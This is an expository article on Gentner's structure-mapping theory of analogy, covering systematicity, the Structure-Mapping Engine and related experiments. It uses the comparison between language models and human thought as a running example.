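# Structure-mapping theory and analogical transfer, with language models as a source for understanding human minds

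## Sources, targets and relations: the basic ideas

Structure-mapping theory is an account from cognitive psychology of how people use something familiar to understand something unfamiliar. Dedre Gentner, a psychologist now at Northwestern University, proposed it in 1983 as a theory of analogy, a comparison between two situations that share a pattern of relations although the things in them may look nothing alike. For example, teachers explain electric current by comparing it to flowing water. Anyone who follows the explanation applies some of what they know about water to electricity and ignores the rest. Gentner wanted to know which parts people apply. A related practical question is what stops them from carrying over things that are false.

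*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) opens by comparing an electric battery to a reservoir. Someone who knows that a reservoir stores energy, and that releasing the water can drive machinery, can work out that a battery also stores energy and releases it to power something else, but won't conclude that a battery is wet.

A newer comparison is between human minds and language models, computer programs that now produce fluent prose. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) suggests that people may start to explain their own speech and thought as if they were language models, predicting likely words from patterns absorbed in the past. The title is Capraro's name for the biased belief that human cognition works like a language model. Capraro offers this as a hypothesis, without direct evidence yet of how common the belief is. What people would do with the program's other properties, such as its lack of a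 body, is much less obvious than what they do with the wetness of water.

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a vast body of documents, adjusting billions of numbers called weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. They then tune the weights on sample instructions with good replies, on people's ratings of the model's answers and, for "reasoning" models, on working through a problem in intermediate text before answering. The finished product usually adds search, stored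 notes and other tools. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts "just next-token predictors" as a description of the mechanism but not of the whole system. In one example, a model with access to online genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Objects, attributes and relations

The source of an analogy (the base, in Gentner's papers) is the familiar side, and the target is the side someone is trying to understand. The reservoir is the source and the battery the target; in the newer example, the language model is the source and human thought the target. Swapping the two can change what an analogy implies. Tversky (1977) pointed out in *Features of Similarity* that "a man is like a tree" implies that the man has roots, while "a tree is like a man" implies that the tree has a life history.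 Likewise, a user who thinks a chatbot has feelings is taking the human mind as the source and the program as the target, the reverse of the case that worries Capraro.

Gentner treats a person's knowledge of either side as a set of objects and a set of statements about them. An object is anything the person regards as a whole, so that a rabbit, a rabbit's ear and a herd of rabbits all qualify. In her notation an object is just a name in small letters, such as *sun* or *planet*. An attribute is a statement about one object: YELLOW(sun) means that the sun is yellow. A relation links two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun), the planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation connects whole statements with one another:

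CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

The sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it. Gentner (1987), in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, gives a rule for finding the order of a statement. Objects have order zero, and a statement is one order higher than the highest-order thing inside it, so "revolves around" is first-order and "causes" is second-order.

In this notation, an analogy is a substitution. The source contains STORES(reservoir, energy), meaning that the reservoir stores energy. Replacing the reservoir with the battery gives STORES(battery, energy), a statement about the target.

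The line between attribute and relation looks clearer in the notation than it is. "The sun is large" looks like an attribute, but it means something like "larger than a typical star", which compares two things. Gentner counts as relations only those that hold between objects within the situation. LARGER-THAN(sun, planet) qualifies because both objects are in the solar system, but the comparison with a typical star does not. She concedes that a logician could rewrite any relation as a property of a single object, but her claim is about how people think of a situation, so predicting what someone will carry over requires knowing how that person sees the source. Two people who compare themselves with a language model may be using quite different sources if one thinks of it as only a predictor of words and the other as a system that searches, checks and revises.

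### Why counting shared features fails

An older and simpler idea is that two things are alike to the extent that they have properties in common. Tversky gave this idea an exact form, the contrast model. Let A be the set of features that a person attends to in object *a*, and B the set for object *b*. The similarity of *a* to *b* is then

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B is the set of features the two objects share, A − B is the set only *a* has, and B − A is the set only *b* has. The function f measures how prominent each set is. The weights θ, α and β are non-negative and vary with the task. If the objects are capital letters and the features are their strokes, E comes out more similar to F than to I, because E and F share more strokes.

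The model also allows similarity to depend on the direction of comparison. Someone who asks how similar *a* is to *b* attends mainly to *a*, so α exceeds β and the distinctive features of *a* reduce similarity more than those of *b*. This fits Tversky's finding when he gave two groups of 77 people the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated a lesser-known country as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. A plain measure of distance cannot produce this result because distance is the same in both directions.

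Counting features predicts ordinary similarity fairly well. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles, and had another 40 list the characteristics of each vehicle. The number of features that two vehicles shared correlated with their rated similarity at 0.68, and the number that only one of them had correlated at −0.36.

Counting shared features does not explain how people judge analogies. Gentner considers a comparison between batteries and reservoirs. If both tend to be cylindrical, mentioning this does not support the analogy, and showing that their shapes differ does not weaken it. She also gives an example from arithmetic, 3:6::2:4 (3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4), where what matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first. By most accounts 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, so a feature count should rank 3:6::2:4 above 3:6::200:400,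 but people see no such difference. In a 1997 article in *American Psychologist*, Gentner and Markman use the example 1:3::3:9. The two 3s are identical, but anyone who pairs them has misread the analogy, because one 3 is the larger number in its pair and the other is the smaller.

Tversky has a partial defence. His features can include an object's function and its relations to other things, so "twice as great" could be one of them, and a large enough weight on it would give the right answer. But the answer then depends on the choice of weight, and the contrast model has no rule for giving relations more weight than shapes or colours. Tversky acknowledged this gap. He thought people interpret a simile by scanning the features of the thing named second and picking those that apply to the first, and he added that the nature of this process "is left to be explained".

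Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, tested the preference for relations experimentally. Twenty undergraduates first described single things, such as cigarettes and time bombs, without knowing what would follow. Then they wrote what comparisons such as "cigarettes are like time bombs" meant and rated how apt each one was. One participant described a cigarette as chopped tobacco in a paper roll, with or without a filter, lit with a match. When interpreting the comparison, the same person left out all these details and wrote only that cigarettes do their damage after a period in which it may not be evident.

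Trained judges scored every answer for relations and for attributes. The descriptions of single things were rich in both, but the interpretations were much richer in relations. This held for all sixteen versions of the comparisons (eight comparisons, each in two orders). Aptness rose with relational content (correlation 0.65). Its correlation with attributes (−0.31) was not statistically significant.

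The correlation rests on only sixteen data points, and it cannot show whether people like a comparison because they find relations in it. The contrast between description and interpretation is the stronger result, since the same people produced both. Gentner and Clement designed the experiment to test Andrew Ortony's theory, a descendant of Tversky's model, which holds that a metaphor matches features prominent in the source with features obscure in the target. They found no sign of that pattern, though they had to measure prominence roughly, by how early a participant mentioned a feature.

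### Kinds of comparison

Gentner uses the distinction between attributes and relations to sort comparisons by which of the two the source and target share. The examples in the table are from her 1983 paper.

| Kind | Attributes in common | Relations in common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | The K5 solar system is like our solar system. |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system. |
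| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system. |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun. |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system. |

Analogy and abstraction have the same entries because they differ only in their source. When the source is the solar system, the hearer has to ignore the fact that the sun is yellow and hot. A "central force system" contains only a central object and something that circles it, so it has no such attributes to ignore.

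A mere-appearance match can be vivid, but it gives little ground for further conclusions. A sunflower looks like the sun, for example, but does not hold planets in orbit. It is not obvious whether the comparison of human speech with a language model's output is a mere-appearance match or an analogy. The sentences resemble each other, but as Capraro stresses, this does not show that similar processes produced them. Yet sentences also stand in relations to one another, as an answer does to a question. In 1987, Gentner left open whether a match in simple first-order relations, without higher-order structure, should still count as mere appearance.

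She treats the differences between the kinds as matters of degree. If two situations share relations, the comparison becomes more literal with each attribute they also share, and no particular number of attributes turns an analogy into a literal similarity. Kool-Aid is like water in almost every respect, whereas heat is like water only in that it flows from one place to another when a difference between the two places drives it. A second continuum runs from analogy to abstraction, along which the objects in the source lose their particular properties until they are little more than placeholders.

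Gentner and Ken Forbus, a computer scientist, watched one man move along most of this continuum as he tried to understand how water behaves in a narrowing pipe. He thought first of water in a constricted hose, later of a train changing speed and of balls bouncing off walls, and finally reached the general law, Bernoulli's principle, that velocity rises and pressure falls in a constriction. Gentner presents this as a single informal observation, but it suggests why the continuum matters to a learner. The hose is easy to think of, but it resembles the pipe in so many ways that it is hard to tell which ones are important. By 1997 Gentner and Markman had drawn a stronger conclusion, that people judge literal similarity and understand analogies by the same process of matching relations.

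### Three stages of transfer

Analogical transfer is the use of a known source to understand or solve a new target. Gentner (2025) divides it into three stages in the encyclopedia article *Analogy*. In retrieval, a person with the target in mind recalls a source from long-term memory. In mapping, the person lines up the two situations and may draw inferences about the target from what is true of the source. In evaluation, the person judges whether the result is coherent, whether it is true of the target and, sometimes, whether it serves their purpose.

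A transfer can fail at any of the three steps. One student might never think of reservoirs, though a teacher can solve this by supplying the comparison. Another might wrongly match a battery with a reservoir by shape. A third might match them correctly but then infer that a battery, like a reservoir, refills when it rains. Rain does help fill reservoirs, so the matching doesn't rule out this inference. The student has to know something about batteries to reject it. Such inferences are harder to check when the target is human thought, because we can't inspect thought as easily as a battery.

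## How two situations are aligned and which relations carry over

Anyone familiar with reservoirs knows a great many facts about them, and the comparison with a battery draws on only a few. Gentner proposed three rules for which facts those are. They need a set of pairings between objects. If the solar system is the source and the atom the target, the sun pairs with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be objects in the source, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ their partners in the target. The rules are then:

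- Drop attributes: A(s₁) ↛ A(t₁)
- Keep relations where possible: R(s₁, s₂) → R(t₁, t₂)
- Prefer systems of relations: R′[R₁(s₁, s₂), R₂(s₂, s₃)] → R′[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₂, t₃)]

Here A is an attribute, R, R₁ and R₂ are relations, and R′ is a higher-order relation that connects other relations. In the analogy from the solar system to the atom, the mapping drops YELLOW(sun) and changes REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) to REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus).

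The preference for systems matters because two situations nearly always share far more relations than are relevant. Gentner and Markman point out that a spider's web and a fishing net both trap prey, but both are also smaller than the Taj Mahal. The problem is worse when people use an analogy to predict something new. *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1991) gives the example of someone who knows that it rains in San Francisco, that San Francisco has a mime troupe, and that it rains in Urbana. The shared rain is no reason to expect a mime troupe in Urbana.

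According to Gentner's systematicity principle, a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a system of interconnected relations that can carry over as a whole.

The metaphor experiment described earlier supports the first two rules, but people may have left out attributes only because cigarettes and time bombs share so few. Gentner and Clement therefore gave ten students 24 new comparisons. In eight, the two things shared mainly relations ("a tire is like a shoe"), in eight they shared mainly attributes ("pancakes are like nickels"), and in eight they shared both. For example, "plant stems are like drinking straws" could mean that both are long and thin or that both bring up liquid to nourish a living thing.

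Where both readings were possible, the students' interpretations still contained more relations than attributes. Over all 24 comparisons, rated aptness rose with relational content (correlation 0.55) and fell with attributes (−0.42), though the sample was only ten people. Gentner and Clement also had raters sort the words from their first experiment's answers by grammar, which leaves less room for judgement. Attribute words, such as ordinary adjectives, were modestly less common in the interpretations (31%) than in the descriptions of single things (38%). The share of relational words, such as transitive verbs, hardly changed (37% and 39%).

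The rules carry a relation over unchanged, so the same R appears on both sides. Gentner chose this because, if two relations only had to be similar, a theory of similarity would have to explain what makes them similar, then what makes their components similar, and so on without end. She assumed that similar relations share some identical component. For instance, "bought" and "took" both involve obtaining something, whereas "bought" and "folded" do not. Gentner and Kurtz (2006), in *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies*, tested how strict people are by asking them to judge pairs of sentences. People commonly accepted relations that overlapped in meaning without being synonyms, but took longer to do so.

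### Matching by role

The rules apply to objects that have already been paired. Two further constraints limit which pairings are allowed, and psychologists call an alignment that meets both structurally consistent. One-to-one correspondence means that each element of one situation matches at most one element of the other. Parallel connectivity means that if two relations match, the things they relate must also match, in the same roles. For example, matching REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) with REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus) requires pairing the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus.

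The paired objects need not look alike. When the poet A. E. Housman compared defining poetry to a terrier defining a rat, he cast himself as the terrier and poetry as the rat. The listener works out these pairs from the relation that the two situations share. Gentner's rules describe people pairing the objects first and then carrying over the relations, which she says is a simplification. A listener who hasn't been told which objects correspond can use matching relations to decide.

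People do not always match objects by role. In a 1993 experiment that Gentner and Kurtz summarise, people looked at pairs of pictures. In one pair, the first picture showed a man repairing a robot, and the second showed a robot working on a car. Psychologists call such a pair a cross-mapping, because similar objects play different roles. The experimenters pointed to the robot in the first picture and asked what went with it in the second. The car matches it by role, since both are being worked on, but about 65% of the answers went to the other robot. When people rated how similar the two pictures were before answering, only about 30% of the answers went to the robot. Comparing the scenes seems to have made the shared relations easier to see.

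### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main worked example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. Physicists have since given up the idea that electrons travel along orbits as planets do, but the analogy still shows how the rules work. Consider two facts about the source:

MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet)

HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet)

In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is more massive than the planets and also hotter. Both are first-order relations between the same objects, yet people conclude from the analogy that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, not that it is hotter. The rule that relations carry over cannot explain the difference, because it applies equally to both.

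The difference lies in what else each fact is connected to. Gentner sets out the connections as equations:

F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

F is the gravitational force between the sun and the planet, G is the gravitational constant and R is the distance between them. The sun has mass mₛ and acceleration aₛ, and the planet has mass mₚ and acceleration aₚ. Since mₚ·aₚ equals mₛ·aₛ, it follows that

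aₚ / aₛ = mₛ / mₚ

If the sun has a thousand times the mass of the planet, the planet accelerates a thousand times as much as the sun, so the planet goes around the sun while the sun barely moves, provided the planet has enough sideways speed not to fall in. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it. The other relations also depend on one another. For example, if the attraction weakened, the distance would increase, other things being equal.

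Temperature does not appear in the equations of orbital motion, so a cooler sun of the same mass would hold its planets in the same orbits. HOTTER-THAN is therefore an isolated relation, while MORE-MASSIVE-THAN belongs to a system with distance, attraction and revolution.

The corresponding equations for the atom, ignoring the sign of the force, are

F = k·qₙ·qₑ / R² = mₑ·aₑ = mₙ·aₙ

Now F is the electrical force, k is a constant, and qₙ and qₑ are the charges of the nucleus and the electron. The masses and accelerations are related just as before, so the much lighter electron revolves around the nucleus. But the match is imperfect, because the masses also produce the attraction in the solar system, whereas the charges produce it in the atom. Someone who carried over the entire system would conclude that gravity holds the atom together. *Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997)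 uses this as an example of a false inference that the analogy suggests.

Few people who understand the analogy could write down these equations. Gentner assumes they need only a vague sense that force, mass and motion go together. Her account also implies that people will carry over different relations depending on how they understand the source. For an astronomer who thinks the sun is hot because of its great mass, HOTTER-THAN belongs to the same system as MORE-MASSIVE-THAN. Systematicity then gives no reason to leave HOTTER-THAN out of the mapping, and the astronomer would have to use what they know about atoms to reject the idea of a hot nucleus.

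### Heat and water

Gentner's other example shows how systematicity chooses between whole groups of facts. A teacher explains why a warm house cools down in winter by saying that heat is like water. Suppose the hearer knows two things about water in a vessel:

AND[CONTAINS(vessel, water), ON-TOP-OF(lid, vessel)]

CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURED(vessel), CONTAINS(vessel, water)], FLOWS-FROM(water, vessel)}

In the upper line, the vessel contains water and has a lid. In the lower line, if someone punctures a vessel of water, the water flows out. With heat in place of water, the house in place of the vessel and the roof in place of the lid, the hearer learns from the upper line that the house contains heat and has a roof, and from the lower line how the house loses heat through a gap.

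The causal statement has the deeper structure. CONTAINS is a first-order relation, AND is second-order because it connects first-order statements, and CAUSE is third-order because one of the things it connects is the AND statement. The description of the lid stops at the second order, so systematicity favours the leak.

Gentner gives two reasons for rejecting the simpler account that people prefer causal relations. Some analogies, such as 3:6::2:4, have nothing to do with causes. And a rule that picked out the "appropriate" knowledge would be vague and would fail for analogies that convey something inappropriate. She compares the mapping rules to grammar. We understand "Man bites dog" before deciding whether to believe it, and the mapping rules likewise produce suggestions that a person then judges.

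The example also shows an exception to the rule about attributes. PUNCTURED(vessel) describes a single object, so it is an attribute, but the analogy would be useless without it. Clement and Gentner state the rule more carefully, saying that attributes matter only if a shared relation governs them. Being punctured matters because it is part of the cause of the leak, while the vessel's colour has no effect on it.

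### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Brian Falkenhainer, Ken Forbus and Gentner built these ideas into a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which they described in 1986 and more fully in 1989. Its input is two descriptions in the notation used here. Some earlier programs had to be given the point of an analogy in advance, which made the computation easier. They designed SME to work without this, because people can understand "Philosophy is language idling" without being told what to look for.

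Gentner and Markman illustrate SME with a conjecture by the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler thought that a "motive power" travelled from the sun to the planets and pushed them around. He wondered whether the earth might move the moon in the same way. The two descriptions are:

Source: CAUSE[TRAVELS(motive power, sun, earth), REVOLVES-AROUND(earth, sun)]

Target: CAUSE[TRAVELS(motive power, earth, moon), REVOLVES-AROUND(moon, earth)]

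SME begins by matching everything that is identical in the two situations, without checking whether the matches fit together. CAUSE matches CAUSE, TRAVELS matches TRAVELS, REVOLVES-AROUND matches REVOLVES-AROUND, and the motive power and the earth each match themselves. SME also pairs objects that fill the same roles in the matched relations, so the sun goes with the earth and the earth goes with the moon. The earth in the source now has two partners, the earth and the moon, which violates one-to-one correspondence.

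Next, the program groups the matches into small clusters that obey both consistency constraints. One cluster contains the three relations, the motive power and the pairs sun–earth and earth–moon. The match of the earth with itself must go into a different cluster. SME then merges compatible clusters into one or a few complete interpretations. Here it produces two: one in which the earth corresponds to the moon because they have the same role, and one in which the earth corresponds to itself because it is the same object.

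SME chooses between interpretations by scoring each one. Every match contributes evidence, and each matching relation passes some of its evidence down to the things it connects. In the table, a match between identical items starts with 1 point and passes half its score to each match directly below it, while a pair of different objects starts with 0. These numbers are illustrative, not SME's actual settings.

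| Match | Own points | Points from above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE with CAUSE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TRAVELS with TRAVELS | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| REVOLVES-AROUND with REVOLVES-AROUND | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Motive power with motive power | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Sun with earth | 0 | 0.75 + 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Earth with moon | 0 | 0.75 + 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 8.75 |

The interpretation that pairs the earth with itself can keep only that match and the motive power, so it scores 2, while the relational interpretation scores 8.75. Removing the higher-order relation CAUSE from both descriptions would lower the relational score to 5.5, a drop of 3.25 points and not just 1. SME can therefore prefer a deep system to a shallow one even when both contain the same number of matches.

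The last step produces new ideas about the target. Suppose that the target contains only REVOLVES-AROUND(moon, earth), which everyone in Kepler's day who followed the argument would have accepted. SME matches it with REVOLVES-AROUND(earth, sun), finds that in the source this statement is part of a causal system, and copies the rest of the system with the objects replaced:

CAUSE[TRAVELS(motive power, earth, moon), REVOLVES-AROUND(moon, earth)]

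This is a candidate inference, a guess that someone still has to check. The target did not include a motive power, so the program adds one as a hypothetical object. Kepler checked such inferences himself. He compared the motive power to light and asked whether it, too, could undergo an eclipse. He decided that it could not, and concluded that the motive power was not sunlight.

The belief that Capraro worries about could arise by the same kind of completion. Someone might think that a language model produces sentences because it has absorbed patterns from text. People produce sentences too, so someone who matches these two facts and fills in the rest will conclude that people do it for the same reason. The matching process cannot test whether that is the whole explanation, or even the main one.

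Systematicity also affects which side of a comparison people choose as the source. Inferences go from source to target, so a comparison yields more of them if the source is the better-connected side. Gentner and Markman report that people who read pairs of passages differing in causal coherence preferred to use the more coherent one as the source and drew more inferences in that direction. This finding adds to Tversky's explanation of why reversing a comparison changes it. It also suggests why a simple account of how language models work might appeal as a source for understanding human speech, since most people have no equally clear account of how speech works.

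Later versions of SME use a faster "greedy" method of merging clusters to build a few good interpretations, and they can extend an existing alignment with further facts from the source. There is some evidence that people also find it easier to extend an alignment than to start a new one. In experiments that Gentner and Markman describe, people read a passage about a debate one sentence at a time. The last sentence put the debater far ahead at the finish line, and people read it faster if the rest of the passage had described the debate as a race than if it had described it as a war. This held only for novel metaphors, perhaps because people already know the figurative meaning of familiar ones.

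Gentner and Clement report that the Structure-Mapping Engine's (SME's) scores for simple story analogies matched people's ratings of how sound the analogies were fairly well. But SME compares descriptions that its users prepare, and critics argue that this leaves out much of the work of finding an analogy.

### Do people prefer shared systems?

The most direct test of systematicity comes from Clement and Gentner, who wrote stories about imaginary planets so that their readers could not rely on what they already knew. One source story is about the Tams, creatures that live on rock and grind minerals out of it with their underbellies. It contains two key facts, each with its own cause:

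- The Tams sometimes stop using their underbellies, because they have used up the minerals in one spot and must move.
- The Tams cannot use their underbellies on a new rock, because an underbelly adapts to the rock it grew up on.

The target story is about robots that use probes to collect data on planets. The robots sometimes stop using their probes, and they cannot use them on a new planet. In one version, they stop because they have used up the data in one place, which matches the Tams' reason. They cannot use the probes on another planet because the probes are too delicate to survive the flight, which matches nothing about the Tams. In the other version, the robots stop because their computers overheat, and they cannot work elsewhere because their probes have adapted to one planet, so only the second cause matches. Each fact therefore has the shared cause for half of the readers.

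In the first experiment, 24 students at the University of Illinois read both stories and rated how well each fact about the robots supported the claim that robots are analogous to Tams. Another 24 read only the robot story and rated how important each fact was to it. In the second experiment, 32 students read the robot story without its two key facts, made a prediction about the robots, and then rated the two missing facts as predictions. The third experiment, with 48 students, was similar, but those who read both stories had to memorise the source story and could not look back at it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and the percentages of readers who predicted each fact.

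| Experiment and measure | Both stories: shared cause | Both stories: different cause | Target only: shared cause | Target only: different cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rating | 6.28 | 4.88 | 5.22 | 5.31 |
| 2, prediction | 53% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2, rating | 6.03 | 4.41 | 4.33 | 5.22 |
| 3, prediction | 53% | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| 3, rating | 5.83 | 4.89 | 4.31 | 5.39 |

Readers of both stories favoured the fact with the shared cause in every experiment. People who had read only the robot story showed no such preference, and in the third experiment they rated that fact significantly lower than the other one, so the preference did not arise because the fact was more plausible for robots. In the first experiment, readers of both stories picked the fact with the shared cause in 76 of 96 choices, and they mentioned the similar cause when justifying 56 of those 76.

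The results are less uniform for individual stories. When students in the second experiment had to choose the better of the two predictions, the preference was statistically reliable for only two of the four stories. For one of the three stories in the third experiment, readers showed no preference, with 37.5% predicting each fact. Several readers had misremembered the causes in that story, which is consistent with the theory because the theory concerns the source as people remember it. Some readers in the first experiment altered the target. They chose the fact with the different cause, then justified it by giving the robots the same reason as the Tams, although the story did not say so.

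These experiments show that people look for a shared system and not just a matching fact, but they do not establish Gentner's claim that form alone is responsible. Every system in the stories was causal, so a person who looked for matching causes, without any general preference for deep structure, would give the same answers. Gentner notes that a program by Patrick Winston, which counted only facts in causal chains, would often behave like hers. Markman points out that people may draw fewer inferences when the relations are not causal. An experiment that separated the two explanations would need systems held together by noncausal relations, such as logical implication or purely mathematical dependence.

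### Can one thing have two partners?

Markman tested systematicity again, along with one-to-one correspondence. His participants imagined a college dean who moves to a new school and uses her experience at the old one to predict what will happen there. At the old school, for instance, the English faculty obtained many research grants, which led them to hire research assistants. At the new school, the computer science faculty also obtain many grants. The participants knew the causes at the new school and had to predict the effects.

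In the first of four studies, 32 people read about three departments at the old school and two at the new one. For half of them, each new department resembled a single old department in both of its facts. For the other half, each new department resembled one old department in one fact and a different old department in the other. The new computer science department, for example, was partly like English and partly like political science. A program that allowed one department to have two partners might infer that the music faculty will hire assistants because the computer science faculty obtain grants. Markman reports that ACME, a rival program that treats one-to-one correspondence as a preference, can produce inferences like this. SME avoids them by putting the conflicting pairs into separate interpretations.

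People noticed that a department could have more than one counterpart. They named an average of 1.41 old departments for each new one when the resemblances were split and 1.06 otherwise. But nobody in the four studies wrote an inference that mixed up facts about different departments. This fits SME's approach, in which a person holds two consistent interpretations and uses them one at a time. The test is not very demanding, though, because even someone with a muddled alignment would see that one department's grants do not pay for another department's assistants.

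The findings on systematicity are stronger. Across the studies, people predicted the effect that followed from the matching cause 2.4 to 4.2 times as often as they predicted other facts about the old school, although there were more of those to choose from. In the first study, each question had one fact of the right kind and five others. People also made many predictions that came from neither school. In the first study, these were about as common as predictions based on the matching cause (0.56 and 0.52 per question). In the last study, Markman took away the description of the old school before people made their predictions. People then made an average of 1.02 predictions per question that came from neither school, compared with 1.41 based on the matching cause. So the analogy guided people's expectations but did not replace their general knowledge.

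The last study also tested matching two things separately from drawing inferences between them. Markman added a sentence saying that the computer science faculty were socially active, like the English faculty at the old school. Of the 78 participants, 66 then said that the two departments corresponded. But when he asked what would follow from the level of research funding in computer science, people drew only 10 predictions from the English department, and only 3 of those concerned social activism. So people don't transfer everything they know about one thing to another just because they see a likeness. They need a connection between the shared feature and the fact in question.

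### Children and unfamiliar devices

Cross-mapped stories provide a harder test, because matching the characters by appearance gives the wrong answer. For example, a child who knows a story in which a dog rescues a cat might have to retell the same plot with a cat rescuing a dog. The child must then match the animals by role rather than by looks. Gentner and Toupin (1986), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, studied how children transfer a plot to new characters. From an early age, children found this easier when similar characters played matching roles. Knowing the causal structure began to help somewhat later, with nine-year-olds transferring the plot more accurately when the story made that structure explicit.

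Surface similarity and causal explanations help adults too. Gentner and Markman describe a study in which people learned to steer a simulated ship from a control panel and then switched to a second panel that worked in an analogous way. They mastered the new panel faster when its controls looked like the corresponding controls on the old one, and also when they had learned a causal explanation for the steps, although the steps were the same with or without the explanation. Surface similarity helps when similar-looking parts play the same role. When they don't, a person needs to understand the system to match the parts correctly, and Gentner and Markman suspect that this takes some knowledge of the subject.

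### The conditions for carrying a relation over

Structure-mapping theory implies that someone who compares a source with a target will carry over a statement about the source if these conditions hold:

1. The statement is part of the source as that person thinks of it. It is a relation, or it is an attribute that a relation in the same system depends on, such as PUNCTURED(vessel).
2. The alignment is consistent. Each element has at most one partner, and when two relations match, the things they relate match in the same roles.
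3. A higher-order relation in the source connects the statement, directly or through other statements, to something that already has a match in the target.
4. The new statement about the target replaces each object with its partner and uses the same partner every time. If an object has no partner, the person assumes a new one.
5. The alignment has a larger and deeper system of matching relations than its rivals, or comes close enough that the person considers it as well.

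These conditions describe a strong tendency that has exceptions. In Clement and Gentner's prediction tasks, 12% and 22% of readers chose the fact that fails the third condition. A statement can also satisfy all five conditions and be false of the target, as with the idea that gravity holds the atom together.

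## Objections to structure-mapping: goals, perception and ready-made representations

None of these five conditions mentions what a person wants from the comparison, and all of them assume that someone has already described both situations as objects and relations. Critics have attacked structure-mapping theory on both points, and the success of neural networks has led others to ask whether people need explicit relations such as REVOLVES-AROUND at all.

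### Does the purpose of a comparison change the alignment?

Keith Holyoak, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in 1985 that a theory of mapping should include people's goals. People usually draw an analogy for a reason, such as solving a problem or predicting what will happen. A familiar source often contains several connected systems of relations, so a preference for connected systems does not determine which one to use, but the person's goal can. As Gentner recounts, Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal".

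*Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1996) describes how, before the Gulf War of 1991, the Bush administration encouraged Americans to compare the crisis with the Second World War, and Saddam Hussein with Hitler, to build support for military action. Structure-mapping can handle Hitler's goal of taking over more countries, because that goal is part of the source and matches Saddam's as any shared relation would. The administration's own goal of building support is part of neither situation, and the dispute is about goals of this kind.

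Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard developed the idea into the multiconstraint theory, in which three pressures act on an alignment at once. They favour structural consistency, pairs of relations with similar meanings, and pairs that matter to the person's purpose. Gentner requires every interpretation to be structurally consistent, whereas the multiconstraint theory allows any of the pressures to give way to the others.

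Their program ACME uses a network with one unit for each possible pair, such as "Saddam = Hitler". Compatible pairs strengthen each other and competing pairs weaken each other, until the network settles on a set of strong pairs. Spellman and Holyoak added goals by weakening every pair that involves only unimportant facts.

Gentner replied in 1989 that goals act before and after alignment, but not during it. They influence which source a person recalls and which facts about it come to mind, and later which results the person uses. This position is hard to distinguish from the view that goals steer the alignment itself, because discarding irrelevant facts beforehand will often produce the same pairs. Spellman and Holyoak therefore looked for cases in which facts irrelevant to the goal still affected the pairs.

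In their first experiment, 104 students read about a country called Anthar on one planet and two countries, Grandus and Minutus, on another. Anthar resembled Grandus in its wealth and Minutus in its kindness. Students who had to recommend trading partners matched Anthar with Grandus more often than with Minutus (54% against 19%). Those who had to recommend members for a humane federation matched it with Minutus more often (58% against 21%). ACME reproduced this reversal from a single set of descriptions when only the importance of the facts changed.

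The second experiment, with 159 students, used a country that was strong militarily and weak economically, so it could match either a military power or a poor country. Students who attended to military matters clearly preferred the military power (65% against 29%), while those who attended to economic matters only slightly preferred the poor country (43% against 35%). When students with one of these goals started from the planet with the two candidates, 32% matched both candidates to the ambiguous country, so they had evidently not discarded the irrelevant facts.

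In both of these experiments, students learned the goal before they read about the planets, so the goal could have changed how they understood the material. The third experiment avoided this by giving 128 students the goal after they had read the plots of two soap operas. In the first plot, Peter is Mary's boss, loves her, and cheats his brother Bill out of an inheritance. In the second, Nancy is John's boss and John loves her, while David is Lisa's boss and Lisa loves him. In one version, Nancy also cheats David and Lisa cheats John. The table shows which relations match under each way of pairing Peter and Mary.

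| Peter's partner | Mary's partner | Relations that match |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy | John | Boss, cheating |
| David | Lisa | Boss |
| John | Nancy | Love |
| Lisa | David | Love, cheating |

Some students had to write an episode of the second soap opera that paralleled an episode about Peter's work, and others had to parallel one about his love life. Nearly all who wrote a parallel episode kept to the assigned theme, and the cheating had no reliable effect on which characters they chose. The students then paired the characters directly. Of the 88 students whose answers could be scored, 72% chose pairs that fit the assigned relation and 65% chose pairs that fit the cheating, which was irrelevant to the task. Spellman and Holyoak conclude that goals reduce the influence of irrelevant facts during alignment but don't eliminate it.

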